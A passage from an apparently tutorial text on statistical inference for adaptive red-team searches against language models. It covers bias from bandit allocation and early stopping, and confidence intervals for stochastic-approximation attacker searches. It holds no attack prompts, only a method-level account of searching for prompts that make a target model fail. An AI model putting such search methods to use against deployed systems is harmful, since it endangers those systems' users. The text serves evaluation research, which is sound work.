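Within a batch the selection probability is fixed, so each term is close to normal whatever happened earlier. The method also works when success rates change from batch to batch, provided the difference between the arms stays the same. It could therefore suit a red-team search whose attacker gets better at both styles as it learns. But the method only estimates the difference between two styles, and it needs enough attempts with both in every batch.

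### How large is the bias, and can the search avoid it?

For searches that update after every attempt, the size of the problem depends heavily on the bandit rule. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, analysed UCB1, the standard rule based on upper confidence bounds. It picks the arm with the highest value of

recorded mean + √(2 log t / N).

Unlike Thompson sampling, UCB1 is stable even when arms tie. The second term of its score falls as an arm accumulates attempts, so the search returns to neglected arms. The result for batches is consistent with this because a search that must commit to a whole batch at a time can't correct itself as quickly.

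Stability guarantees a normal distribution only in the limit, and Wang and colleagues show that UCB1 approaches that limit very slowly. When several arms tie for best, the bias after T steps, measured in standard errors, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T). In their example, three arms tie, the rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 0.99, and the run has 1,000 steps. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level then wrongly concludes that an arm's mean is below its true value 6.8 percent of the time, and about 6.6 percent of the time at 10,000 steps. A developer who used this test to certify that a style's success rate is below some limit would pass too many unsafe models.

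Two-sided intervals are less affected. The downward bias makes one kind of miss more common and the other less common, and to first order these effects cancel. The bias is also small for verdicts of 0 and 1, whose standard deviation is at most 0.5. With three tied styles that each succeed half the time and 1,000 attempts in total, Wang and colleagues' formula gives a bias of about half a percentage point, while the ordinary interval extends 5.4 points on each side. Under this rule, allocation is a minor source of error compared with reporting the best of 200 prompts. The bias is somewhat larger relative to the standard error for an arm clearly worse than the best than for a tied arm, but Wang and colleagues regard the worse arm's small number of attempts as the bigger limitation.

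Halder, Pan and Khamaru changed the search itself so that ordinary intervals work. They multiply the variance of Thompson sampling's random draws by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the run. Multiplying the variance by v divides the expression inside Φ by √v, so past luck has less influence on the next choice. They tested this on four arms, two of them tied for best, with 10,000 steps per run and a factor of about 10. Over 10,000 runs, coverage stayed close to nominal for every arm at confidence levels from 75 to 99 percent.

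Their proof allows at most two arms to tie for best. Yan and Zhong extended it to any number of tied arms, and proved that adding a bonus for rarely tried arms also works. They ran 5,000 simulations with six arms, three of them tied for best. Coverage stayed clearly below 95 percent at every run length under standard Thompson sampling, but came close to 95 percent under both altered versions.

These changes make the search use more attempts on weaker arms. The resulting loss is usually measured as regret, the expected reward that the algorithm gives up compared with always using the best arm. In red-teaming, regret is the number of failures that the search misses. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (Halder, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that an algorithm cannot meet the paper's version of the stability condition if its regret is guaranteed to stay within a fixed multiple of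 √T, the best possible rate in the worst case. Some added regret is therefore unavoidable. The paper also alters EXP3, a bandit algorithm that adjusts the selection probabilities directly, so that it meets the condition. This raises regret by at most a factor that grows like a power of log T. With three identical arms and 100,000 steps, each arm's share of the attempts settled near one third.

These remedies suit a search that chooses among a few fixed strategies and tries each many times, but they don't carry over easily to other kinds of search. A gradient-guided token search may test a string only once, so the sample size for that string never grows. If an attacking model learns during the run, each style's success rate changes too, so there is no single μₖ for the interval to cover. And an evaluator who uses a stable bandit but reports only its best style again has the problem of selecting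 a winner.

### Runs that settle in different places

Suppose a search always commits early to one of two families of prompts. Half of all runs settle on a family that makes the target fail 20 percent of the time, and the other half settle on one that makes it fail 60 percent of the time. The average failure rate over runs is 40 percent.

An evaluator completes one run and tests 1,000 prompts from the family it found. The ordinary interval extends 2.5 percentage points on each side if the run found the weaker family and 3.0 if it found the stronger one. It contains that run's own failure rate, the path-average rate, about 95 percent of the time. But it almost never contains the average over runs, which is 40 percent, because the recorded rate would have to be more than ten standard errors away from the run's true rate.

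The variance of the recorded rate p̂ over repeated runs shows what the formula leaves out. If P is the true rate of the family that a run finds, then

Var(p̂) = E[P(1 − P)]/n + Var(P) = 0.20/1000 + 0.04 = 0.0402.

The ordinary formula estimates only the first term. The second term is 200 times as large, and adding prompts within a run does not reduce it. The correct standard error for the average over runs is about 20 percentage points, while the ordinary formula gives about 1.4.

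The same result follows from the kind of covariances that made Miller's standard errors for DROP too small. Over repeated runs, any two verdicts from the same run have a correlation of 0.04/0.24, or one sixth, because they share a family. This correlation is weak, but it applies to all 499,500 pairs, so the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information about the average over runs as six prompts, each from a separate run.

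An evaluator also can't detect this problem from a single run. Every prompt in the run comes from the same family, so nothing in the data indicates that the other family exists. The cumulative success rate levels off in both kinds of run, at either 20 or 60 percent, much as the rates in CART's runs did. The evaluator can measure the second term only by repeating the run.

The bandit simulations can't show how much real red-team runs differ from one another, which has to be measured. When two arms are equally good, the overall success rate has the same expected value however a run divides its attempts between them. The ordinary interval is riskiest for searches that can get stuck, such as a mutation search whose later prompts all descend from its early survivors.

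### Stopping when the result looks good

The ordinary interval can also fail when an evaluator looks at the results to decide when to stop, even if the prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution with no search.

Suppose the true failure rate is 10 percent and an evaluator hopes to show that it is higher. After every 20 prompts, the evaluator computes a Wilson interval from all the results so far. The evaluator stops once the whole interval lies above 10 percent, or after 100 prompts at most.

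| Prompts so far | Failures needed to stop | Chance of stopping at this look | Chance of having stopped by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 40 | 8 | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| 60 | 11 | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| 80 | 14 | 0.7% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 16 | 1.3% | 10.0% |

Checking the results once, after 100 prompts, would lead to the false conclusion 4.0 percent of the time. (The nominal one-sided error rate is 2.5 percent, but the normal approximation is imperfect at this sample size.) Checking five times raises the error rate to 10.0 percent. The earliest stops also produce the highest reported failure rates, since 5 failures in 20 prompts is 25 percent and 16 in 100 is 16 percent. A developer who keeps testing until the model looks safe makes the opposite error for the same reason.

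With no limit on the number of looks, the false conclusion becomes certain. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a running average repeatedly deviates from its true value by about √(2 log log n) standard errors. This deviation grows very slowly but without limit, so it eventually exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Sequential tests avoid this by using wider limits that hold at every look.

Many searches have a stopping rule built in, because they stop working on a goal once they have broken it. Shin and colleagues work out the bias for an evaluator who stops at the first hit. If each attempt succeeds with probability μ, the number of attempts N has a geometric distribution and the recorded rate is 1/N. Its expected value is

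E[1/N] = μ log(1/μ) / (1 − μ).

If a search retries each goal until it succeeds, an evaluator who computes a rate for each goal and averages them will overstate the success rate per attempt. The expected average is 25.6 percent when the true rate is 10 percent, and 4.7 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. Dividing total hits by total attempts is much more accurate. If 1,000 goals all have a true rate of 10 percent, the search needs about 10,000 attempts to break them all, which gives an estimate of about 10 percent.

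Shin and colleagues prove more generally that stopping sooner after good results and choosing the arm with the best record both bias an average upwards. The way a bandit allocates its samples biases the average downwards, so the net bias depends on the algorithm. They prove that lil'UCB, a bandit algorithm that stops once it has identified the best arm, records a mean for the chosen arm that is too high on average. A red-team search that stops on success and reports its best style resembles this case, so the rate it reports is more likely to be too high than too low, though the rates it records for other styles may be too low.

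## What does Polyak-Ruppert averaging estimate, and why is the average close to normal?

The bandit searches above divide their attempts among a few fixed styles. Other searches adjust one or more numbers, such as the weights of an attacking model, by a small step after each result. This method is called stochastic approximation, and Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published the first version in 1951. A central limit theorem holds for it even though every step depends on earlier results. The theorem concerns the attacker state that the search approaches, so deriving a failure rate from it takes further work.

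### The Robbins-Monro recursion

Robbins and Monro wanted to find the point where a function m(θ) equals zero, when they could only measure m with noise. Their procedure starts from a guess and repeats

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + ηₜ Zₜ, with Zₜ = m(θₜ₋₁) + ξₜ.

Here Zₜ is the noisy measurement, ηₜ is the step size, and the error ξₜ has mean zero given the history. A search for the highest failure probability g(θ) can use the slope g′(θ) as m, since the slope is zero at the peak.

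Suppose an attacker has one adjustable number θ, the formality of its prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the target's failure probability is g(θ) = 0.60 − (θ − 0.7)². It peaks at θ* = 0.7. The search doesn't know this. At each step it tests one prompt at formality θ + 0.1 and one at θ − 0.1 (keeping θ between 0.1 and 0.9 so that both are possible), and estimates the slope as

Zₜ = (Y⁺ − Y⁻) / 0.2,

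where Y⁺ and Y⁻ are the two verdicts. For this g, the expected value of Zₜ is exactly the slope, −2(θ − 0.7). But a single measurement can only be 5, 0 or −5, while the true slope at θ = 0.6 is 0.2. Any one step is nearly all noise, and the search makes progress only because the noise cancels over many steps.

The usual step size is ηₜ = η t^(−α), with α between 1/2 and 1. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.6, the first step can move θ by 0.5 and the ten-thousandth by only 0.002. The steps still add up to infinity, so θ can move any distance, but their squares have a finite sum, which limits the accumulated noise. Steps that shrink as fast as 1/t are riskier because the starting error can fade too slowly. With ηₜ = 0.1/t, this search would still have about 14 percent of its starting error after 10,000 steps, compared with practically none for α = 0.6.

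### The theorem

The Polyak-Ruppert average is the plain average of the states, θ̄ₙ = (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n. David Ruppert in 1988, and Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky in 1992, showed that under suitable conditions

√n (θ̄ₙ − θ*) → Normal(0, A⁻¹ S A⁻¹).

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Inference for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, restate this result and its assumptions in modern form. A is the curvature at the optimum, meaning how fast the expected update changes as θ moves away from θ*. For a search that climbs g, A is −g″(θ*). S is the variance of the error ξₜ at the optimum. With several parameters, A and S are matrices, and the covariance has the inverse of A on each side of S, so statisticians call it a sandwich covariance. With one parameter, it is S/A².

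In the formality example, A = 2. Near the peak, each of the two prompts fails with probability 0.59, so S = 2 × 0.59 × 0.41 / 0.2² = 12.1. After 10,000 steps, or 20,000 attempts, the standard error of θ̄ₙ is √(12.1/4)/100 = 0.017, and a 95 percent interval for the best formality is θ̄ₙ ± 0.034.

A sharp peak is easy to locate because small departures from it greatly reduce the number of failures the attacker finds. If the peak were ten times flatter, A would be 0.2 and the standard error would be 0.17, which is almost too large to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1. S measures how noisy the search's feedback is, and four times the noise variance doubles the standard error. When the attacker has many parameters, the peak may be sharp in some directions and flat in others, so the same run can estimate one parameter precisely and another poorly.

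The interval covers θ* = 0.7, a setting of the attacker, not the failure probability at that setting, which is 0.60. The average of the states also differs from the average of the verdicts, which estimates the path-average rate.

### Why average at all?

The last state θₙ also converges to θ*, but more slowly. *Online Statistical Inference for Stochastic Optimization via Kiefer-Wolfowitz Methods* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2021) gives its limiting distribution. With one parameter, the variance of θₙ is about ηₙS/(2A). In the example, the last state has a standard error of 0.035 after 10,000 steps, twice that of the average. After a million steps, its standard error is five times the average's.

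With steps of η/t, a search's last state can be as precise as the average, but only if η is close to 1/A, and the evaluator doesn't know A. Jin, Xiao and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Zeroth-Order Stochastic Gradient Algorithm*, describe this weakness in the early theorems about the last state. Averaging gives the same precision without requiring the evaluator to know A.

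Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, shows that when the search fits a correctly specified probability model, the Polyak-Ruppert average has the same limiting variance as the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the lowest attainable in standard statistical problems.

### The idea of the proof

Let δₜ = θₜ − θ* be the distance from the optimum. Close to θ*, the expected update is nearly a straight line, m(θ) ≈ −A(θ − θ*). Putting this into the recursion gives

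δₜ = (1 − ηₜA) δₜ₋₁ + ηₜ ξₜ.

Each error ξₖ therefore enters the state with weight ηₖ, and every later step shrinks what is left of it by a factor of 1 − ηA. Its total effect on all the states from step k onwards is

ηₖ [1 + (1 − ηₖ₊₁A) + (1 − ηₖ₊₁A)(1 − ηₖ₊₂A) + …] ξₖ.

If the steps all had the same size η, the bracket would be a geometric series with sum 1/(ηA). Multiplying by η gives a total effect of ξₖ/A, which doesn't depend on the step size, because a larger step adds more of each error but also makes it decay faster. With A = 2, the multiplier on ξₖ is 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.5 for η = 0.1, and 0.01 × (1 + 0.98 + 0.96 + …) = 0.5 for η = 0.01.

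Real step sizes shrink during the run, and the last errors don't have time to take full effect. Chewi shows that the weights still approach 1/A on average, provided α is below 1. An error at step t takes roughly t^α/(ηA) steps to fade, which becomes a vanishing share of the run. In the example it is about 1,260 steps at the end of a run of 10,000, so the share is not yet negligible. What remains in the limit is

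θ̄ₙ − θ* ≈ (1/A) × (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)/n.

The right-hand side is an average of martingale differences multiplied by a constant. By a central limit theorem for martingale differences, it is close to normal if the average of the errors' conditional variances converges to a fixed S and the errors have a finite moment of some order above two. The second condition holds in the example because |Zₜ| is at most 5.

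The straight-line approximation requires α to exceed 1/2. For a smooth function, its error is at most proportional to δₜ², which shrinks like t^(−α). The sum of these errors over the run, divided by √n, is of order n^(1/2 − α). This goes to zero, but with α = 0.6 the run must be about a thousand times longer to halve it. The formality example has no such error because its slope is exactly a straight line. With a lopsided peak, the error is present and the normal approximation can be poor in runs of realistic length.

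### Estimating a mean

The theorem can be checked on a problem with a known answer. Suppose X₁, X₂, … are independent draws with mean μ and variance σ², and let the update be

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + ηₜ (Xₜ − θₜ₋₁).

The expected update is μ − θ, so the root is μ, A = 1 and S = σ². The theorem gives the average of the states a variance of σ²/n for large n, which is also the variance of the ordinary sample mean. Chewi works through the version with normally distributed draws.

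If the draws are verdicts on a frozen attacker with a failure probability of 0.3, then σ² = 0.21. After 10,000 trials, the average of the states has a standard error of 0.0046. With ηₜ = t^(−0.6), the last state has a standard error of about 0.020, because it mostly reflects recent trials. With ηₜ = 1/t, the last state is the sample mean. So for a frozen attacker, Polyak-Ruppert averaging is a more complicated way to estimate the failure rate than dividing hits by attempts, but it becomes useful when the draws depend on θ.

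### Adaptive choice is no obstacle

The proof requires the errors to have mean zero given the past, but they don't have to be independent. The prompts at step t may therefore depend on every earlier verdict, as long as the measurement Zₜ is right on average for the state that produced it.

The variance of the errors ξₜ depends on the state, and so on the past. This is not a problem when the state converges, because the variance then converges too. Thompson sampling with two equally good styles lacks this property, because its split between them never converges.

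The classical result assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, which is false for a search that generates its own prompts. Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy (2022), in *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, let the data distribution at each step depend on the current state and prove that the average is still asymptotically normal. The curvature then has a static part, which describes how the update changes with θ on fixed data, and a dynamic part, which describes how the data change with θ.

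Suppose a search keeps a bar θ, the average danger score of its recent prompts, and writes new prompts to match it. The bar follows the update for estimating a mean, with Xₜ as the score of the latest prompt. If the expected score were fixed, A would be 1. Suppose instead that it is 0.2 + 0.5θ, so a higher bar leads to more dangerous prompts. The expected update is then 0.2 − 0.5θ, the bar settles at 0.4, and A = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the same score variance, the standard error is twice as large as with a fixed expected score. A score that is high by chance raises the bar, which raises later scores, so each error counts twice. If the coefficient on θ were 0.9 instead of 0.5, each error would count ten times, and if it were 1, the bar would never settle. Cutler and colleagues therefore require the data to respond to the state more weakly than the update corrects it.

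An evaluator who ignored the feedback and used A = 1 would report an interval half as wide as it should be. Adaptivity therefore affects the correct width even when the average is still close to normal.

It also affects what the average estimates. The bar settles where it equals the average score of the prompts it produces. Cutler and colleagues call such a point an equilibrium, which may not be the state with the best result. A search that follows the true slope of g moves toward a peak, because that slope includes the effect of θ on the prompts. A search that trains on its own past successes as if they were fixed data may settle elsewhere. If the judge's mistakes depend on θ, the search moves toward the peak of the recorded failure rate, and the interval is for that peak.

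### What the theorem does need

The search has to converge, and it has to reach the same point in every run for the interval to have its usual meaning. If g has two separate peaks, different runs may converge to different points, and averaging the states within one run doesn't fix this.

The optimum must also be an isolated point with positive curvature. On a flat ridge, A is zero, so the formula divides by zero. Low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune language models, produces such ridges because it stores the change to a weight matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, and many pairs have the same product. *Online Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Data* (Li, Liang and Zhang, 2023) therefore gives intervals for linear functions of the product, not for the separate factors.

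The theorem also doesn't apply when g peaks at the edge of the allowed range. If an attacker uses one fixed style with probability θ and another otherwise, then g is a straight line in θ, with no curvature anywhere. Its highest point is at 0 or 1, where the attacker always uses the better style. Cutler and colleagues explicitly require the optimum to lie in the interior.

Chen, Lee and colleagues assume positive curvature everywhere, which few searches could satisfy. In later work, Li and colleagues impose their curvature condition only near the target, but they must also assume that the path's average squared distance from the target goes to zero and that the accumulated error of the straight-line approximation is small compared with √n. For a complicated attacker, most of the difficulty is in showing that these assumptions hold.

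Finally, the steps must shrink, but slowly. If they stay constant, the states keep fluctuating around the optimum, and on a lopsided peak even their long-run average differs from it. Steps that reach zero at a planned end date are popular for training neural networks, but they can also cause problems. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* (2026) studies such schedules for Q-learning, a method that learns the value of actions by trial and error. It argues that the average of all the states may not converge to the right answer, so it analyses averages over the last part of the run.

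### Searches that see only outcomes

Most red-team searches can't compute a slope, so they have to infer it from results. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proposed doing this by comparing nearby settings in 1952, and the formality search is a version of their method. With d parameters, the modern form picks a random direction v, measures the objective at θ and at θ + cv for a small gap c, and moves along v in proportion to the difference.

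Chen, Lai and colleagues prove that the average of the states is still asymptotically normal, with the same curvature but a larger noise matrix,

Q = E[ v vᵀ S v vᵀ ].

The increase in variance depends on the number of parameters, d. If S is the identity matrix and v is a random coordinate direction, Q is d times S. With 100 parameters, the standard error is therefore ten times what it would be with measured gradients. If v is normally distributed instead, Q is slightly larger, at d + 2 times S.

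Testing several directions per step reduces the variance per step but uses more queries. The formulas of Chen, Lai and colleagues for directions drawn without repeats give these figures for 100 parameters:

| Directions per step | Queries per step | Variance after a fixed number of steps, relative to measured gradients | The same variance × queries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
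| 10 | 11 | 10 | 110 |
| 100 | 101 | 1 | 101 |

The last column is the fair comparison for an evaluator with a fixed total number of queries. Extra directions reduce the variance by at most about half, and it remains roughly a hundred times as large as it would be with access to gradients.

These results also assume that the measurements within a step share the same random draw, so that most of the noise cancels when the search subtracts one from the other. This rarely holds in red-teaming, because a target model normally samples each response afresh, and the two verdicts then have independent noise. In the formality example S is proportional to 1/c², so halving the gap quadruples S. Fixing the target's random seed would help only partly. A verdict jumps between 0 and 1, so the variance would still grow like 1/c even in a favorable case.

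The search can keep the gap fixed instead. Comparing θ + c with θ − c then gives an unbiased estimate of the slope of a smoothed curve, whose value at θ is the average of g from θ − c to θ + c. The ordinary theorem applies to the smoothed curve, and the interval is for that curve's peak. In the formality example, this peak coincides with the peak of g because g is symmetric, but in general they differ. Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for normally distributed directions and bound the shift in the peak. They assume two measurements with a shared random draw and leave the case of a single measurement per draw to future work.

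### Attackers trained by policy gradient

A policy gradient avoids the gap altogether. Suppose the attacker in state θ writes prompt x with probability π_θ(x), and recall that f(x) is the chance that the prompt produces a failure. Then g(θ) = Σₓ π_θ(x) f(x), and differentiating gives

g′(θ) = Σₓ π_θ(x) f(x) × (d/dθ) log π_θ(x).

The slope is the expected value of Yₜ × (d/dθ) log π_θ(Xₜ), evaluated at the current state. So one prompt and one verdict give an unbiased estimate of the slope, and the errors are martingale differences. Computing the estimate requires the attacker's own probabilities but no access to the target's internals. This method is the basic form of the reinforcement learning that trains attacking models such as GPT-Red.

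The central limit theorem also applies if the search meets the other conditions, but proofs for policy-gradient problems are recent and narrow. *Toward Optimal Statistical Inference in Noisy Linear Quadratic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents its theorem as the first for averaged policy gradients. The theorem covers systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which are far simpler than a language model writing prompts. Common training practices, such as reusing old attempts or discarding near-duplicates, can also bias the slope estimate, and the updates then move toward a different point.

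### When each observation depends on the last

Some searches violate even the condition that errors have mean zero given the past. If a search creates each new prompt by mutating the latest one, the two prompts will be similar. When the latest prompt was unusually successful for the current θ, the next one probably will be too, so its expected error is positive.

Li and colleagues treat the case where the observations form a Markov chain, meaning that the distribution of the next observation depends only on the present one. In their proof, each observation's contribution includes its expected effect on all later ones. The noise then splits into martingale differences and terms that become negligible in the average. This works if the influence of past observations fades quickly enough.

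The average still has a normal limit, but S becomes a long-run variance, which is the variance of a single error plus twice the sum of its covariances with all later errors. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the long-run variance is 1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3 times the variance of a single error. An interval computed without the covariances would be only about 58 percent as wide as it should be.

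In their theorem, the rule that generates the next observation is fixed, and only the update depends on θ. A mutation search changes that rule as it runs if it also tunes how it mutates. Li and colleagues name a 2010 result by Faming Liang as the closest classical one for that situation. Liang lets the rule depend on the current state and still proves that the average is asymptotically normal.

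## Can the variance be estimated from one run, and do the intervals reach 95 percent coverage?

The limit theorem gives an evaluator a confidence interval for the optimum θ* only if the evaluator knows the limiting variance V = S/A². The interval is then

θ̄ₙ ± 1.96 √(V/n).

In the formality search, V is 12.1/4, or about 3.02. We could calculate it because we made up the failure curve. A real evaluator has to estimate V, usually from the same run that produced θ̄ₙ.

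### Why the spread of the states is the wrong measure

The evaluator would use the sample variance as V if the draws were independent, but doing so with the states of a search gives an interval that is far too narrow.

Neighbouring states are highly correlated, so 10,000 of them contain far less information than 10,000 independent draws. Close to the optimum, each state retains a fraction 1 − ηₜA of the previous state's distance from θ*, which is also roughly the correlation between the two states. At the end of a formality run of 10,000 steps, ηₜ is 0.0004 and A is 2, so the correlation is about 0.9992.

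The spread of the states also shrinks towards zero as the steps get smaller, while V stays fixed. A state's variance around θ* is about ηₜS/(2A), which averages 0.003 over the formality run, or a thousandth of V. An interval based on the sample variance is therefore about 32 times too narrow and contains θ* in only about 5 percent of runs. A longer run makes the problem worse. After a million steps, the interval would be about 126 times too narrow.

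### Estimating the noise and the curvature separately

Chen and colleagues, who restated the limit theorem in modern form, proposed two ways to estimate V from one run. The plug-in estimator replaces S and A by averages taken along the path. With one parameter,

Ŝ = (Z₁² + … + Zₙ²)/n, Â = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n, V̂ = Ŝ/Â²,

where Zₜ is the slope measured at step t and aₜ is a measurement of the curvature at the same state. With several parameters, Ŝ and Â are matrices and the estimate is Â⁻¹ŜÂ⁻¹. The states converge to θ*, so the averages converge to the S and A that belong to θ*. A program can keep running totals and doesn't need to store the data.

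Chen and colleagues had in mind the fitting of statistical models, where each data point contributes a loss with a known formula, and a computer can differentiate that formula twice. In a red-team search the noise is easy to estimate but the curvature is not. In the formality search, Zₜ² is 25 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they agree, so Ŝ is just 25 times the share of pairs that differ. Measuring the curvature takes three verdicts:

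a = (2Y(θ) − Y(θ + c) − Y(θ − c)) / c².

With c = 0.1, a single measurement has a standard deviation of 120, while the true curvature is 2. Reducing the standard error to 10 percent of the curvature would take about 360,000 measurements, or more than a million queries to the target. A wider gap would reduce the noise, but it would also bias the estimate of the curvature at the top unless the peak is an exact parabola, as it is in our example.

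The size of the matrix A is another obstacle. If an attacking model has a million trainable weights, A has a trillion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights.

### Batch means

The batch-means estimator of Chen and colleagues needs only the states. It cuts the run into consecutive blocks and measures how much the block averages vary. If block k contains nₖ states with average mₖ, and m is the average of all the states in the M blocks used, then

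V̂ = (1/M) Σₖ nₖ (mₖ − m)².

The average of a long block has a variance of about V/nₖ around θ*, just as the average of the whole run has a variance of about V/n. Multiplying each squared deviation by nₖ therefore puts short and long blocks on the same scale. In the formality search, the average typically differs from θ* by 0.10 for a block of 300 states and by 0.04 for a block of 1,900, and both 300 × 0.10² and 1,900 × 0.04² are about 3.0.

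The blocks have to be long enough for their averages to be nearly independent, and that length changes during the run. Smaller steps take longer to wipe out an old error, so later blocks must be longer. Chen and colleagues approximate the correlation between the states at steps j and k as

exp( −A (ηⱼ₊₁ + … + ηₖ) ).

They therefore choose the blocks so that the step sizes in each one add up to the same total. With ηₜ = η t^(−α) and M + 1 blocks, numbered from 0, block k ends at step

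eₖ = n × ( (k + 1)/(M + 1) )^(1/(1−α)).

For n = 10,000, ten blocks and α just above 1/2, the exponent is about 2, so the blocks end at steps 100, 400, 900, 1,600, 2,500, 3,600, 4,900, 6,400, 8,100 and 10,000. The evaluator discards the first block, because the search may still be far from the optimum, and keeps the other nine, which contain 300 to 1,900 states each.

With η = 0.1, the step sizes in each block add up to 2. If A is 2, the correlation between the two ends of a block is exp(−4), or about 0.02, and the block averages are close to independent. If the peak is ten times flatter (A = 0.2), the correlation is exp(−0.4), or 0.67. Neighbouring blocks then have similar averages, so the averages vary too little and the interval is too narrow. The block boundaries are the same in both cases because the rule that sets them doesn't use A, which the evaluator doesn't know.

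With nine blocks, the standard error of V̂ would be about √(2/9), or 47 percent, of V even if the blocks were independent. Using more blocks would reduce this noise, but the blocks would be shorter and more strongly correlated. Chen and colleagues find the best balance at about n^((1−α)/2) blocks. With α near 1/2 this is n^(1/4), or 10 blocks for a run of 10,000 steps and 18 for a run of 100,000. The error in V̂ then shrinks like n^(−(1−α)/4), which is roughly n^(−1/8), so halving it takes a run 256 times as long.

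Despite this slow rate, batch means are practical because an evaluator can apply them to the saved states of a finished search without changing the search program. They can also give one variance per parameter without building the full matrix.

### Updating the estimate during the run

The block boundaries depend on n, so if an evaluator extends the run, all the boundaries move and the program has to recompute the averages from the old states. Chen and colleagues also give a rule for runs of unknown length, which sets the separation between blocks in advance based on a target error.

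Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Covariance Matrix Estimation in Stochastic Gradient Descent Through Bias Reduction*, describe a fully online version that Wanrong Zhu and colleagues published in 2023. At each step i, it takes the ℓᵢ states from the start of the current block up to i, and computes how far their sum Tᵢ lies from ℓᵢθ̄ₙ. The estimate is

V̂ = Σᵢ (Tᵢ − ℓᵢθ̄ₙ)² / Σᵢ ℓᵢ.

The estimator therefore also uses unfinished blocks, and the program stores only a few running totals. The error shrinks at the same slow rate as before. Wei and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that this estimator also works for some functions that have kinks or lack a simple bowl shape, which are somewhat closer to the problems in red-team search.

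Wei and colleagues' own estimator shrinks the error faster. Let xᵢ be the deviation of state i from its expected value. They start from an identity for the square of a sum:

(x₁ + … + xₙ)² = Σᵢ [ 2xᵢ (x₁ + … + xᵢ) − xᵢ² ].

The expected value of the left side, divided by n, equals n times the variance of θ̄ₙ and converges to V. The right side pairs every state with all the earlier ones. The evaluator doesn't know the expected values, so they have to use deviations from θ̄ₙ instead. But deviations from an average add up to zero, so the full formula would give zero in every run. Wei and colleagues therefore pair each state only with the most recent ℓᵢ states. Older states are almost uncorrelated with it, so leaving them out introduces little error.

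This window has to grow slightly faster than the search's memory. Wei and colleagues let it grow like C i^α log i, with C greater than 1/η. If it grew only like i^α, a fixed share of the covariances would always fall outside it, and the estimate would stay too low however long the search ran. This condition is hard to meet when the search takes small steps. In the formality search, where η is 0.1 and α is 0.6, the window at step 10,000 would have to contain about 23,000 states, more than twice the 10,000 that exist by then.

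The error of this de-biased estimator shrinks like n^(−(1−α)/2) √(log n). Wei and colleagues compared it with online batch means over 500 simulated runs of a linear regression with 20 parameters and 200,000 steps. The true variance matrix had ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The typical error per entry was about 0.19 for the de-biased estimator and 0.28 for online batch means. The de-biased estimate was better but still fairly rough, even after 200,000 steps on an easy problem.

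Another option is the bootstrap, which runs many copies of the search with randomly reweighted updates and estimates the variance from the spread of their averages. In model fitting, all the copies can reuse the same stored data, but in a red-team search they would drift to different attacker states and need different prompts, so a hundred copies would need roughly a hundred times as many queries.

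### Cancelling the variance

In *On Constructing Confidence Region for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhu and Dong (2019) avoid needing an accurate estimate of V by keeping the number of blocks fixed, however long the run. The spread of the block averages then remains a noisy estimate of V, but the noise has a known distribution. The squared error of θ̄ₙ and the squared spread of the block averages are both proportional to V, so V cancels from their ratio.

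Student's t interval for a small sample works the same way. With one parameter and ten blocks of equal length, whose averages have standard deviation s, the interval is

θ̄ₙ ± 2.26 s/√10.

The multiplier 2.26 comes from the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom and replaces 1.96. Zhu and Dong found by simulation that the multiplier is about 1.71 for ten blocks that grow as in Chen and colleagues' method. It is smaller because the short early blocks vary more and make s larger.

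Random scaling, which Sokbae Lee and colleagues applied to these searches in 2022, cancels V without any blocks. It compares the average after each step s with the final average:

R = (1/n²) Σₛ s² (θ̄ₛ − θ̄ₙ)².

The 95 percent interval is θ̄ₙ ± 6.75 √(R/n). The multiplier is large because R averages only about V/6 and is very noisy.

Both methods need the whole path of accumulated error to resemble Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The basic limit theorem is not enough because, as Li, Liang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Weak Convergence Rates for Partial-Sum Processes of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation*, it describes only the total error at the end of the run, while these intervals depend on how the error accumulated along the way.

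Li and colleagues prove how quickly this happens. A larger α reduces the error from treating the expected update as a straight line, but it also delays the full effect of each random error, which makes the path smoother than Brownian motion. Even with well-behaved noise, the best compromise is at about α = 2/3, where the distance between the path and Brownian motion shrinks like n^(−1/6). An evaluator can't convert this distance directly into percentage points of coverage error.

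| Method | What it needs | Error in V̂ | Longer run needed to halve the error, α near 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Curvature at every step, a matrix inverse | n^(−α/2) | 16 times |
| Batch means | The states, and n in advance | n^(−(1−α)/4) | 256 times |
| Online batch means | Running totals of the states | n^(−(1−α)/4) | 256 times |
| De-biased | Running totals of the states | n^(−(1−α)/2) √(log n) | About 30 times from n = 10,000, 24 times from n = 1 million |
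| Fixed number of blocks, random scaling | The states, special multipliers | No estimate of V | Does not apply |

### Coverage in simulations

Chen and colleagues tested their two estimators on linear and logistic regression with 5 to 200 parameters. They ran each setting 500 times, with 100,000 steps per run. They also computed intervals with the true limiting variance, which a real evaluator would not know. The table gives their results for uncorrelated inputs and about n^(1/4) blocks.

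| Coverage of nominal 95% intervals | Plug-in | Batch means | True limiting variance |
|---|---|---|---|
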